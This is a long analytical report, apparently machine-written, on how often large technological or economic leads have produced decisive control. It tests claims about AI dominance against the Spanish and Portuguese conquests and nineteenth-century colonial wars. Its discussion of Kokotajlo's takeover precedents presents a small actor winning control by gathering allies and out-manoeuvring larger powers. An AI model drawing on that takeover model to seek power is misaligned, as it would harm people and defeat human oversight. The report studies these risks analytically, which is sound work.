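# How often large technological or economic leads have produced decisive control, and what the record says about AI

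## What counts as a lead and what counts as decisive control

A lead is the gap in technology or economic output between the most advanced actor and the next. Some leaders came to rule the people they had overtaken. Others lost their lead when rivals bought the technology, copied it, or joined forces against them. Historians usually study these episodes one at a time, but we can also look at them together and ask how often the holder of a large lead gained decisive control over others.

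The question matters today mostly because of the argument that artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the economy, and that the leader in AI will therefore dominate the world. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world", a line quoted in the title of GZERO Media's *Whoever becomes the leader in [artificial intelligence] will become the ruler*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail* that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will give "a decisive military advantage". In July 2026 Donald Trump told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to The Morung Express' *Trump says US must win AI race*.

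Even if the short argument is right about how much AI will change, it does not follow that the leader will gain decisive control, since a technology can transform every economy it reaches without putting anyone in charge of the others. The argument also needs the premise that whoever leads in a technology of that importance usually ends up dominating those who are behind. People who make the argument rarely state this premise, and it is the part that history can test.

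In notes for an online reading group, KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, pointed out that AI systems could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone control, because different parties might own the copies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to the same notes, argued that new technologies normally spread to everyone, or in wartime to one coalition, so anyone who expects AI to give a small group control has to explain what makes AI unusual. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, identified four claims in the case for an American race against China: AI could in principle give a superpower control of the world; American control would be good; the United States could gain it soon enough to justify the cost; and racing would remain its best option even after rivals responded. Debate tends to focus on the last claim and take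 the other three for granted. The economist Jason Furman expects coming first to matter only in some areas, according to Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*.

### A lead in what, and over whom

"Lead" has no single obvious meaning. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the winner of an AI race must lead in, by how much and for how long, and why model quality should count for so much more than manufacturing, energy, logistics or alliances. These are fair questions, because the size of the American lead depends on the measure. Stanford's AI Index, as MeriTalk reported it, put the top American model only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rival in March 2026, but counted 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

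In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) tracks three gaps separately: how good each side's AI is, how widely its economy uses that AI, and how much hardware it has to run it on. None of these gaps is in itself power over anyone. Sytsma notes in an online summary of the same title that the model traces income gaps and does not cover military or geopolitical power.

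Whether a lead gives decisive control depends on the size of the leader as well as the size of the lead. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Its budget would then be equivalent to ten trillion dollars, still a modest fraction of world output. In the comments on KatjaGrace's notes, one reader thought this estimate was too high, since a project would only need to be strong enough to defeat, say, the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that a thousandfold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

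A technical edge that makes a small firm a good business can give a great power overwhelming force, because the great power starts with a much larger share of the world's output. A state that already produces a quarter of that output, as the United States roughly does, would match everyone else combined if it tripled its productivity while everyone else's stayed the same.

### Three levels of control

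The strictest standard of control comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The advantage required changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also require a much larger advantage than destroying it, because a dominant power has to be safe from other people's attacks, including future ones.

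No one has ever dominated the whole world. If only world dominance counted as decisive control, the answer to "how often?" would be "never". KatjaGrace suggested also looking for actors who gained a decisive advantage on a smaller scale, so this report uses three levels of control. Local control is lasting rule over a defeated people, such as Spain's rule over central Mexico after 1521. Regional dominance is supremacy over all rivals in one region, such as that of the United States in the Western Hemisphere since the late nineteenth century. World dominance is supremacy over all rivals everywhere, and its only examples are hypothetical, such as a state that disarmed all others and kept them disarmed.

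The political scientist John Mearsheimer, in The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, doubts that any state can reach the third level. He considers even the United States only a regional hegemon, because it is so hard to project power across oceans and subdue distant great powers, and because nationalism makes a hostile country so hard to rule. These are strong reasons, but they are drawn from the technology and politics of the last two centuries, and a new technology might weaken them.

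*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton need not be a conqueror (a democratic world republic would qualify), and a decisive technological lead is only one route to it. The two powers in this definition can distinguish control from mere victory at any scale. Spain had both in Mexico for three centuries. The United States has the first in its hemisphere but not the second, since it does not tax Canada. Regional dominance therefore covers a wider area than local control but gives less power over it, a difference that matters when both are counted in the same tally.

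### Having an advantage and using it

Bostrom's definition concerns what the holder could do, so a holder who declines to use the advantage still has it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to impose its rule on the Soviet Union, but that restraint alone is not evidence that it lacked the means. Sytsma makes the same distinction for economies, using "decisive economic advantage" for a state of competition in which an early lead widens by its own feedback until the follower cannot restore balance. The term describes a capacity for dominance and implies no intent to exercise it.

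The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, accepts that Bostrom kept willingness separate from ability but argues that it belongs in the definition, because an option that an actor would never take, even in retaliation, hardly counts as an advantage. For example, a terrorist group might be willing to use a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few who are immune. A democracy would not, so the weapon would be useless to it. Under this definition, the holder needs both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own.

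A definition that counts only control actually exercised works better for predicting what a particular government will do, but worse for counting past cases. It groups leads that were too small with leads that their holders chose not to press, and the two have opposite implications for a future holder with fewer scruples.

North Sentinel is a small island in the Bay of Bengal whose people, somewhere between tens and hundreds of them, live with stone-age technology and have met outsiders with violence. Mateusz infers from their case that even a gap as wide as the one between them and an industrial state does not let the stronger side impose its will "at an acceptable moral cost". The inference depends on that last phrase, because any modern navy could seize the island. Doing so would cause appalling harm to the islanders, and Mateusz concedes that no government has much to gain by it. North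 Sentinel is therefore evidence about whether stronger states are willing to take control, and hardly any evidence about whether they are able to.

### From lead to control in five steps

A good deal can go wrong between holding a lead and ruling anyone. Five conditions cover most of it.

1. The lead is large enough to win wars. The colonial wars of the nineteenth century are the obvious place to look for leads of this size. The holder may not have to fight, since a weapon that everyone can see may make others back down. Against a nuclear-armed state the bar is far higher, because the leader must also take away its victim's means of striking back.
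2. The lead lasts until its holder uses it. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first user to others through trade, copying, migration or spying, works against this. Britain's industrial lead eroded in just this way.
3. Balancing does not cancel it. Balancing means that weaker states arm or ally to stop the strongest from dominating them. They may also strike first: Mateusz notes that China might attack the United States if it expected an American breakthrough to be close.
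4. The holder chooses to use it. Cost, conscience, fear of retaliation and plain uncertainty about the result can all stay a government's hand.
5. Victory becomes lasting rule. American military superiority since 1991 belongs here, because the hard part of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq came after the opening campaigns.

The chance of control is the product of the chances of these steps:

P(control | lead) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

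The vertical bar means "given". The first factor, p₁, is the chance that a large lead is large enough to win wars. Each later factor is the chance of its step given that all the earlier steps have occurred. If each of the five factors is 0.7, their product is about 0.17, so a leader with good odds at every step ends up in control only about one time in six. For even odds overall, each factor would have to be about 0.87.

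Very different histories can produce the same overall probability. Four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.2 also multiply to about 0.16. If the weak step is the holder's choice, a more ruthless holder would succeed about four times in five. If it is the last step, turning victory into rule, ruthlessness might help much less. So it matters where past leaders failed, as well as how often.

The steps may also be correlated, in which case multiplying probabilities that someone has guessed one at a time can be badly misleading. Suppose half of all large leads are overwhelming, with a 0.95 chance of passing each of the five steps, and half are middling, with a 0.45 chance. The average chance at each step is still 0.7 across all leads, and multiplying five 0.7s together gives 17%. But 77% of the overwhelming leads and 2% of the middling ones pass all five steps, so about 40% of all large leads produce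 control. The formula is correct, but it requires the chance of passing each step among leads that have passed the earlier ones. Leads that pass the first step are disproportionately overwhelming, so their average chance of passing the second is 0.79 rather than 0.7.

Correlation can also make the true probability lower than the product of the steps' separate probabilities, because success at the first step can make failure at the third more likely. A bigger lead frightens rivals more, and frightened rivals arm faster. Mateusz cites the Soviet bomb programme, which the American bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spurred on.

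Each level of control requires its own set of five numbers. At the third step, an expedition trying to control one kingdom faces few rivals, whereas a state trying to control the world has to overcome all its rivals at once.

### Base rates and reference classes

Estimates of these chances have to start from past cases. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of a given kind. For example, an insurer setting the premium for a new driver starts from the share of last year's new drivers who had an accident. The reference class is the set of past cases chosen as comparable. The insurer could use all new drivers, only those under twenty, or only those under twenty in the same city, and would get a different base rate each time.

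In an essay in The National Interest, Mearsheimer counts one regional hegemon in modern history, the United States, and five great powers that made serious attempts and failed: Napoleonic France, Wilhelmine Germany, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. That gives a base rate of one in six. But his cases are great powers that tried to dominate their region, while the short argument about AI concerns actors with a large lead. Some of his six had no great technological lead over their main rivals, and his list leaves out any state that was far ahead but never made the attempt. The rate therefore depends on which cases are included. It also depends on how each is scored, since counting just one of the five failures as a success would raise it to one in three.

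Counting the steps separately yields more evidence from a short list of cases. A lead that eroded before anyone used it is only a failure in a count of conquests, but it is direct evidence about p₂. Later steps have fewer cases, and the estimate of p₅ has the fewest behind it, because only leads that survived the first four steps can show how often victory turns into lasting rule.

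## Small expeditions that overthrew or seized much larger states, 1500 to 1550

Between 1519 and 1533, two Spanish expeditions that each began with a few hundred men brought down the two largest empires in the Americas. A few years earlier, Portuguese fleets carrying one or two thousand soldiers had seized several of the busiest ports in the Indian Ocean. Few other small leads appear to have produced control so directly.

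Spain kept both empires for about three centuries, so these two expeditions completed all five steps from lead to control. The reasons for their success are disputed, and the proposed explanations are better weapons, cunning, smallpox, and the very large numbers of local people who fought on the Spanish side.

### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 100 sailors, 14 small cannon and about 15 horses. The governor of Cuba had already tried to cancel his command. The Mexica of Tenochtitlan, an island capital of perhaps 200,000 people, ruled the inland Aztec Empire, a network of tribute-paying city-states. Estimates of the empire's population range from several million to 27 million, the figure in *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia in the Sixteenth Century* (Scammell, 1980).

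The expedition's first hard fighting, in September 1519, was against Tlaxcala, a city-state that had held out against the Aztec empire for decades. *Native conquistadors* (Carballo 2021) describes the battles at Tecoac and Tzompantepec, where the Spaniards entered Tlaxcalan territory. The Tlaxcaltecs pinned the expedition on a hilltop for two weeks, then joined it because they saw a chance to overturn the old order. They supplied tens of thousands of warriors, knowledge of the terrain and local ways of fighting, and a refuge.

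Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest on 8 November. Within a week he had taken the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage, and for about half a year he tried to rule the city through him. In the spring of 1520 Pánfilo de Narváez landed with more than 1,400 men and orders to arrest Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast with some 240 soldiers, captured Narváez in a night attack and persuaded his men to switch sides. While Cortés was away, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city's people rose against the Spaniards.

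Cortés came back in June with 1,300 soldiers and 96 horses, as large a Spanish force as he ever led against the city. Horses were useless among the canals and broken bridges, and the defenders threw missiles from flat roofs and attacked from canoes. Moctezuma died (Spanish and Aztec accounts each blame the other side), and on the night of 30 June the Spaniards fled. They lost between 800 and 1,200 men, and their Tlaxcaltec allies lost about 4,000. A week later, on the open plain of Otumba, about 600 survivors and 800 Tlaxcaltecs, with 13 horses and no cannon, met an Aztec army of ten to twenty thousand. A cavalry charge killed its commander, and the army broke up.

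Smallpox reached central Mexico that year, probably with Narváez's men. It killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, and Maxixcatl, one of the lords of Tlaxcala. Cortés's carpenters built thirteen brigantines, small warships with sails and oars, to control the lake around the city. When the final siege began on 26 May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 86 horsemen, 16 cannon and between 50,000 and 200,000 local allies. Roughly 80,000 warriors with 400 war canoes opposed him, though the highest estimates are 300,000 warriors. The brigantines cut off supplies while the cannon broke down barricades. But on 30 June the defenders trapped one assault party, killed or captured about 2,000 of the allies, and captured dozens of Spaniards, whom they later killed. The city fell on 13 August.

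### Peru, 1532 to 1572

Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 men, more than sixty of them mounted. The empire was larger than the Aztec one and in much worse condition. An epidemic had killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir around 1526. Two other sons had then fought a civil war, which one of them, Atahualpa, had just won.

On 16 November 1532 Atahualpa came to meet the Spaniards in the square of Cajamarca. He brought several thousand attendants, few of them armed, and left an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. Pizarro had hidden his men in the buildings around the square. They fired their few guns, charged on horseback, killed the attendants with swords and lances, and seized the emperor without losing a man. The guns and horses worked mainly by shocking the attendants, who had never faced either and had no room to run. The army outside did not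 attack, probably because it feared for Atahualpa's safety.

Pizarro collected a huge ransom for the Inca emperor Atahualpa, executed him in 1533, and entered the capital, Cuzco, that November with the help of Incas who had lost the civil war. He then ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped in 1536 and besieged about 190 Spaniards and their Andean allies in Cuzco for most of a year. His forces destroyed four relief columns but could not retake the city. The last independent Inca stronghold fell in 1572, forty years after Pizarro captured Atahualpa at Cajamarca.

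Within a few years of first contact, the Incas had learned a good deal about Spanish weapons and begun to adopt them, but the Spaniards and their allies already held the capital. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024), a review of recent histories, reports the archaeologist R. Alan Covey's examples of Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

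### The Indian Ocean ports, 1510 to 1515

Vasco da Gama brought the first Portuguese ships round Africa to India in 1498. By 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque and King Manuel had a plan for Portugal, a country of about 1.5 million people, to seize the ports that controlled the Indian Ocean's trade and shut everyone else out.

In January 1510, Albuquerque and Fernando Coutinho, the marshal of Portugal, attacked Calicut on the south-west coast of India with somewhat under 2,000 men. Coutinho's troops reached the palace and scattered to loot it. The defenders killed him, wounded Albuquerque and drove the rest back to their ships. A few weeks later Albuquerque took Goa with help from Timoja, a Hindu sea captain who wanted its Muslim ruler out. The Sultan of Bijapur's army forced him out in May, but he returned in November with about 1,500 men, retook the city and held it.

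In August 1511 Afonso de Albuquerque took Malacca, on the strait between the Indian Ocean and the China Sea, with about 1,100 men, some of them Indian. The Sultan had perhaps 20,000 men, war elephants and plenty of artillery. The Portuguese captured the bridge that joined the two halves of the town but could not hold it overnight. They returned two weeks later with a tall junk from which they could fire down on it. Albuquerque's 1513 attack on Aden, by the mouth of the Red Sea, failed after too many men crowded onto the scaling ladders and broke them. In 1515 Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, gave in to his fleet, which carried some 1,500 Portuguese and 700 Indian soldiers.

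Portugal's opponents in western India were much better armed than the Aztecs. *Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker 2008) finds that firearms were in use in Gujarat and the Deccan by the 1490s. Portugal's advantages were full-rigged ships that carried heavy guns and fortresses that a small garrison could defend.

### A modest edge against a vastly larger state

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo 2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, uses these three campaigns to argue against a simple model in which a conqueror has to be stronger than everyone else combined. Christiano's estimate that a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity follows that model. By the same reasoning, Cortés would have had no chance, since by Kokotajlo's count he landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan alone had.

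The argument depends on the claim that the Spanish and Portuguese lead was modest. In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo pointed out that the arquebuses of the time took two minutes to reload, so the men fought mostly with swords. Many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec quilted cloth because it was nearly as good and more comfortable. The conquistadors were also nearly wiped out several times.

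If the weapons were only somewhat better, something else must explain the size of the victories. Kokotajlo proposed "strategic and diplomatic cunning". He doubted that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it expertly, and left, although they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He guessed that the invaders' cunning came from experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. He also noted that the conquerors won while fighting one another, as Cortés did with Narváez.

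Subrahmanyam and Parker call the contest in Mexico and Peru "a deeply unequal one", since the defenders had never faced handguns or steel weapons. Steel, cavalry and disciplined infantry had been common in Europe and Asia for well over a thousand years, so an army from ancient Rome would have had much the same edge if it could have crossed the Atlantic. But in Tenochtitlan in June 1520, 1,300 men with this equipment lost badly to defenders who chose their ground well. The Spaniards' lead was very large in an open field but small in a city full of canals, and it was never large enough for them to do without help.

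### How much smallpox did

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected, in the discussion of the essay, that Kokotajlo had largely left out the main cause, which was disease. The peoples of the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other diseases that the Europeans carried, and by some estimates these eventually killed 90 to 95% of them. In Peru, disease had killed the emperor and started the civil war before Pizarro arrived. Barnett compared the Americas with Africa, where many peoples had weapons no better than the Incas' but shared Europe's immunities, and where Europeans could not conquer much of the interior until the late nineteenth century. On this view, the conquests are evidence about pandemics much more than about small leads.

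Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque. He also argued that even if disease removed 90% of the defenders, a small force that took a region 10,000 times its size would still have beaten a region 1,000 times its size, which is nearly as surprising. He thought the real losses at the time were closer to half than 90%, and that smallpox struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies.

Barnett answered that a state that loses 90% of its people may lose almost all of its ability to resist, rather than keep a tenth of it, because its chain of command collapses and nobody tends the fields. Kokotajlo accepted that this was the crux. For a while he added a caveat that his lesson held "in times of chaos and disruption", but he dropped it after reading several histories.

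The order of events in Mexico helps a little in judging how much disease mattered. Cortés had entered the capital, seized the emperor and been driven out before the epidemic did its damage, so disease explains neither his early success nor his expulsion. The siege that took the city came after both the epidemic and the great growth of his alliance, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Africa is a poor control because malaria killed Europeans there, which means disease favored the defenders instead of having no effect.

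Other American peoples show that lack of immunity did not make quick conquest inevitable. The Mapuche of southern Chile and the Maya of Yucatán had no more immunity than the Aztecs, and they too suffered epidemics. Yet the Mapuche kept their independence until the nineteenth century, and one Maya kingdom, that of the Itza, lasted until 1697.

Disease probably mattered most in turning victory into lasting rule. Suppose 1,000 Spaniards made up 1% of a coalition of 100,000, and smallpox spared them. If it killed half of their allies, the Spaniards would make up 2% of the coalition, and if it killed 90%, about 9%. An epidemic that struck both native sides equally would leave the balance between them unchanged but make the Spaniards stronger relative to their own allies. Kokotajlo raised this possibility but was unsure whether disease had enabled the Spaniards to betray their allies after Tenochtitlan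 fell. It seems very likely that it did, given the repeated epidemics over the following century and the additional settlers arriving with every fleet.

### Whose conquest it was

The historian Matthew Restall would object to how both men put the question. His *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) attacks the idea that a handful of Spaniards defeated an empire. The conquistadors' local allies vastly outnumbered them, so Publishers Weekly described the war as "in many respects a civil war between natives". Stefan Rinke, one of the historians Dyck reviews, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. Restall has since criticised even his own phrase "native allies", because local leaders often recruited the Spaniards.

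The numbers at the siege support him. About 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside at least 50,000 allies, so they made up at most 2% of the army. The coalition may have been about as large as the force inside the city, or larger, so the siege may not have been a case of a small army beating a large one.

Part of this fits the account of conquest that Kokotajlo later gave in a talk. He described a takeover as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades people to obey, wins a fight, gains allies and uses them in the next fight. A force that grows this way never has to be stronger than everyone at once. But Restall's work undermines the explanation that the Spanish won by superior cunning. Tlaxcala's leaders were shrewd too. They used the foreigners to destroy an enemy they had never been able to beat alone, and then secured privileges and partial self-government from Spain for the rest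 of the century.

The Tlaxcaltecs may have misjudged what the Spaniards would do next. Carballo explains that a dominant city in central Mexico took tribute from the places it defeated and largely left their politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcaltecs had little reason to expect that Spain was starting to build an empire of direct control. The weaker states therefore sided with the Spaniards against the local power they already feared, rather than balancing against the Spaniards. By the time the Spaniards were the stronger of the two, the local power was gone.

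Even then Spanish rule spread slowly. Restall counts the idea that the conquest was complete among his myths. The conquistadors left most native rulers in place at first and worked through the existing systems of tribute and labour. Spain gained local control as defined earlier, but the two years from landing to victory were only the time it took to bring down the Aztec capital.

### Why Portugal took ports and not empires

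In Asia the same combination of ships, nerve and local help achieved much less. Scammell argues that European success everywhere came largely from exploiting divisions in local societies, and describes how Albuquerque at Goa pressed everyone into service from musicians to mercenaries with war elephants. Yet Goa was a coastal city, and the Sultanate of Bijapur, which lost it, survived until 1686. Subrahmanyam and Parker say that a force like the one Pizarro used to destroy the Incas, 168 men with 67 horses, could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire in India. Resenha Crítica's *The First World Empire*, a review of a volume on Portuguese warfare, reports that any military advantage Portugal had in western India did not allow it to control much territory.

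The political scientist J. C. Sharman goes further and disputes the "military revolution" thesis, which credits European expansion to a combination of heavy artillery, new fortresses, gun-armed ships and infantry drill developed in Europe's own wars. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman (2018) argues that the expeditions Europeans sent to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked this combination. He argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans got ahead by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states. In *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman (2019) adds disease in the Americas to this explanation and denies that Europeans had any general military superiority in the period.

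Europeans' trading rights in Asia and Africa mostly depended on the goodwill of local powers such as the Mughal and Chinese empires, according to a Times Higher Education review of *Empires of the Weak*. Europeans lost more often than they won against the Ottomans, the only non-European enemy they fought using large professional armies. The reviewer accepts the familiar story of guns and empire for the years after 1800.

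Parker's argument seems stronger on the coasts, because it is hard to explain how about a thousand men held Malacca without crediting their ships and walls. Sharman's is stronger everywhere else. Both leave a problem for Kokotajlo's essay, which says Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513. He failed to take Aden that year, and without it Portugal could never close the Red Sea route. Of the three commanders, only Albuquerque had neither a huge advantage in weapons nor help from disease, and the places he took were small. Mexico and Peru were vast, but the Spaniards there had far better weapons and were helped by epidemics. None of the three is an example of a modest lead winning a large state.

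### The expeditions that failed

In his essay, Kokotajlo rejected the objection that he had picked famous winners, writing that the conquistadors did not have a few successes among many failed attempts. When someone at the talk asked about failures, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

Several other expeditions failed. Narváez, whom Cortés had captured, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. Hunger, disease and Apalachee archers wore them down, and four of them reached Mexico eight years later. Hernando de Soto's failure is more telling because he had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca. He landed in Florida in 1539 with some 600 men and more than 200 horses, better equipped than Pizarro had been, and like Pizarro he seized local rulers as hostages. In October 1540 the people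 of Mabila, in what is now Alabama, ambushed him. He won the battle and killed a great many of them, but he lost supplies, horses and men. He died on the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his army got out alive.

Centralised states were easier to take over quickly because a conqueror could use the existing government. Atahualpa's subjects obeyed his orders across thousands of kilometres even when he was a prisoner, whereas a chief on the Mississippi could command only a few towns. De Soto had the weapons, experience and cunning, but there was no empire there for him to capture.

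In Chile, the Spanish lost their military lead as the Mapuche learned how they fought and acquired horses. Pedro de Valdivia founded Santiago in 1541 with about 150 Spaniards, then pushed south into Mapuche country, where there was no capital to seize. One of the Mapuche war leaders, Lautaro, had worked as a servant in Valdivia's household and knew how Spanish cavalry fought. In December 1553 his warriors killed Valdivia and every Spaniard with him at Tucapel. The Mapuche later bred their own horses, and after another victory in 1598 they destroyed or emptied all the Spanish towns south of the Biobío river.

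Ceylon followed a similar course over a longer period. The Portuguese built a fort at Colombo in 1518, survived a siege and dismantled the fort in 1524. They later returned and took control of the lowlands, but the highland kingdom of Kandy destroyed the armies they sent against it in 1594, 1630 and 1638.

The table covers the better-known attempts by small Iberian or Iberian-backed forces to take a state, a people or a port. An attempt counts as a success if, over the following decades, the attackers held most of what they had come for. It counts as stalled if they kept only part of it, or gained a foothold but soon withdrew. The numbers are for Europeans except where marked, and most are rough.

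| Attempt | Date | Force | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coutinho and Albuquerque, Calicut | 1510 | under 2,000 | Defenders drove them back to the ships | Failed |
| Albuquerque, Goa | 1510 | 1,500 | Took it, lost it, retook it | Succeeded |
| Albuquerque, Malacca | 1511 | 1,100, some Indian | Portuguese until 1641 | Succeeded |
| Albuquerque, Aden | 1513 | 1,400 to 2,500, some Indian | Ladders broke; he withdrew | Failed |
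| Albuquerque, Hormuz | 1515 | 1,500 | Portuguese fort until 1622 | Succeeded |
| Colombo fort, Ceylon | 1518–24 | small garrison | Left after six years | Stalled |
| Cortés, Mexico | 1519–21 | 500, later 1,000 | Aztec Empire fell | Succeeded |
| Alvarado, Guatemala | 1524 | 420 | Conquest, then years of revolt | Succeeded |
| Montejo family, Yucatán | 1527–46 | 400 in the first attempt | Withdrew twice, then held the north | Stalled |
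| Narváez, Florida | 1528 | 300 | Four men reached Mexico | Failed |
| German Welser company, Venezuela | 1529–46 | several hundred | Found no empire; heavy losses | Failed |
| Pizarro, Peru | 1532–33 | 168 | Inca Empire fell | Succeeded |
| Alvarado, Quito | 1534 | 500 | Lost many men in the Andes; sold out to rivals | Failed |
| Almagro, Chile | 1535–37 | 500 | Turned back | Failed |
| Jiménez de Quesada, the Muisca of Colombia | 1537 | 170 | Took the highland kingdoms | Succeeded |
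| De Soto, south-eastern North America | 1539–43 | 600 | About half got out | Failed |
| Coronado, south-western North America | 1540–42 | 350 | Turned back | Failed |
| Valdivia, Chile | 1540–53 | 150 | Held the centre, lost the south | Stalled |

Seven of the eighteen succeeded, or 39%. Counting the three stalled attempts as successes raises the share to 56%.

Kokotajlo could fairly say that an expedition that never found a state worth conquering is no evidence about conquest. Removing Narváez, the Welsers and Coronado for that reason leaves seven successes in fifteen, or 47%. The table has six outright failures in the Americas, which is the low end of his guess. If the high end is right and six more expeditions belong in the count, the share drops to seven in twenty-four, or 29%. Even if the eighteen expeditions were a fair sample of independent attempts, the margin of error from chance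 would be more than twenty percentage points either way. They were not independent, because the same men, money and methods passed from one expedition to the next. The list supports only a rough success rate, somewhere between three in ten and just over half.

The success rate per expedition also understates the danger to any one target. Spain and Portugal could lose a few hundred men and try again, as they did in Yucatán and at Goa, while no American state could send a fleet to attack Spain. If each attempt has a 39% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.61³, or about 77%. In practice the attempts were not independent, because defenders learned from each failure. Spain kept trying to conquer the Mapuche for almost a century after Valdivia founded Santiago, and in 1641 it signed a treaty that recognised their independence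 south of the Biobío.

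## Superior weapons in colonial wars and in wars since 1945

Three centuries after Albuquerque took Goa in 1510, Europeans still held little of Africa beyond trading forts and coastal colonies. By 1914 they ruled almost all of it, along with most of southern Asia. People who say that superior technology brings domination are usually thinking of the wars of that century. In the lists political scientists have compiled of these wars and later ones, the stronger side won far less often after the First World War than before it.

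### How much land Europeans took

Historians often write that Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. The economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, traced both numbers to a 1973 book that gave no source, then recalculated them. He got 83% to 84.4% for 1914. For 1800 he got 36% to 51%, depending on how much of their claimed land in the Americas and Russian Asia Europeans really controlled. The gain over the century was therefore roughly a third to a half of the world's land.

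Besides colonies, these totals include Europe itself (8% of the land) and former colonies such as the United States. The political scientist Paul MacDonald puts the share that European powers controlled by the First World War at 40%, according to *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 6* (McAllister, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), a set of reviews of his book *Networks of Domination* (2014). The independent countries of the Americas and Russia's lands in Asia probably account for most of the difference between 40% and 84%.

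### Steamboats, quinine and rifles

Europeans had armed ships on every ocean well before the Industrial Revolution, as Hoffman points out, so industry cannot explain all of their expansion. In *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to *Power over Peoples*, the historian Daniel Headrick (2010) attributes even the British conquest of India to tactics and organisation rather than better weapons. But he argues that this older advantage had reached its limits by the early nineteenth century. Afghans drove out a British army, France had to make an enormous effort in Algeria, and expeditions into tropical Africa kept failing. Industrial technology then removed several of these obstacles.

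A sailing warship could bombard a port, but only a steamer could easily go up a shallow river against the current. In 1842 a British fleet with steamers went up the Yangtze and blocked the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. The Chinese government signed a peace treaty about six weeks later.

Malaria had kept Europeans out of the African interior. In 1841 fever killed dozens of the Europeans on a British expedition up the Niger. In 1854 William Baikie took a steamer up the same river, gave his crew quinine every day, and brought all of them back alive.

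Guns improved the most. Soldiers with muzzle-loading muskets fired two or three times a minute and usually stood to reload. The breech-loading rifles that European armies adopted in the mid-nineteenth century took a cartridge at the rear of the barrel, so a soldier could fire several times faster and reload lying down. The Maxim gun of 1884 fired about 500 rounds a minute.

The telegraph let governments use these forces from a distance. A letter from London to India took months by sailing ship, but after 1870 a cable message took hours. A governor in trouble could therefore ask for troops at once, and steamships could bring them within weeks.

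Headrick calls technology a "necessary, if not sufficient, explanation" for the conquests of the period in Africa and Asia.

### Omdurman, Isandlwana, Adwa and Afghanistan

On 2 September 1898, at Omdurman on the Nile, about 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, which ruled Sudan, attacked an Anglo-Egyptian army half the size. General Herbert Kitchener had built a railway across the desert to supply his troops, and gunboats supported them. His artillery opened fire at nearly three kilometres, and his troops fired rifles and Maxim guns as the attackers came closer. About 11,000 Mahdists died, and Kitchener lost 48 men. Britain, nominally together with Egypt, then ruled Sudan until 1956, so this lead passed all five steps to control.

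Armies with better guns sometimes lost battles. On 22 January 1879 about 20,000 Zulus, armed mostly with spears, overran a British camp at Isandlwana in southern Africa. They killed more than 1,300 of its roughly 1,800 defenders, who had breech-loading rifles and two field guns. The British commander, Lord Chelmsford, had left the camp unfortified and marched off with half of his force. But the Zulus could not stop Britain from sending reinforcements, and on 4 July Chelmsford burned the Zulu capital.

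Ethiopia stopped an Italian invasion in 1896. At Adwa, on 1 March, between 15,000 and 18,000 Italian and Eritrean troops met an Ethiopian army of perhaps 100,000. Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying modern rifles from Europeans, including the Italians. His army killed 6,000 or 7,000 of the invaders, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year. Forty years later Italy came back with aircraft and poison gas, took the country, and held it for five years.

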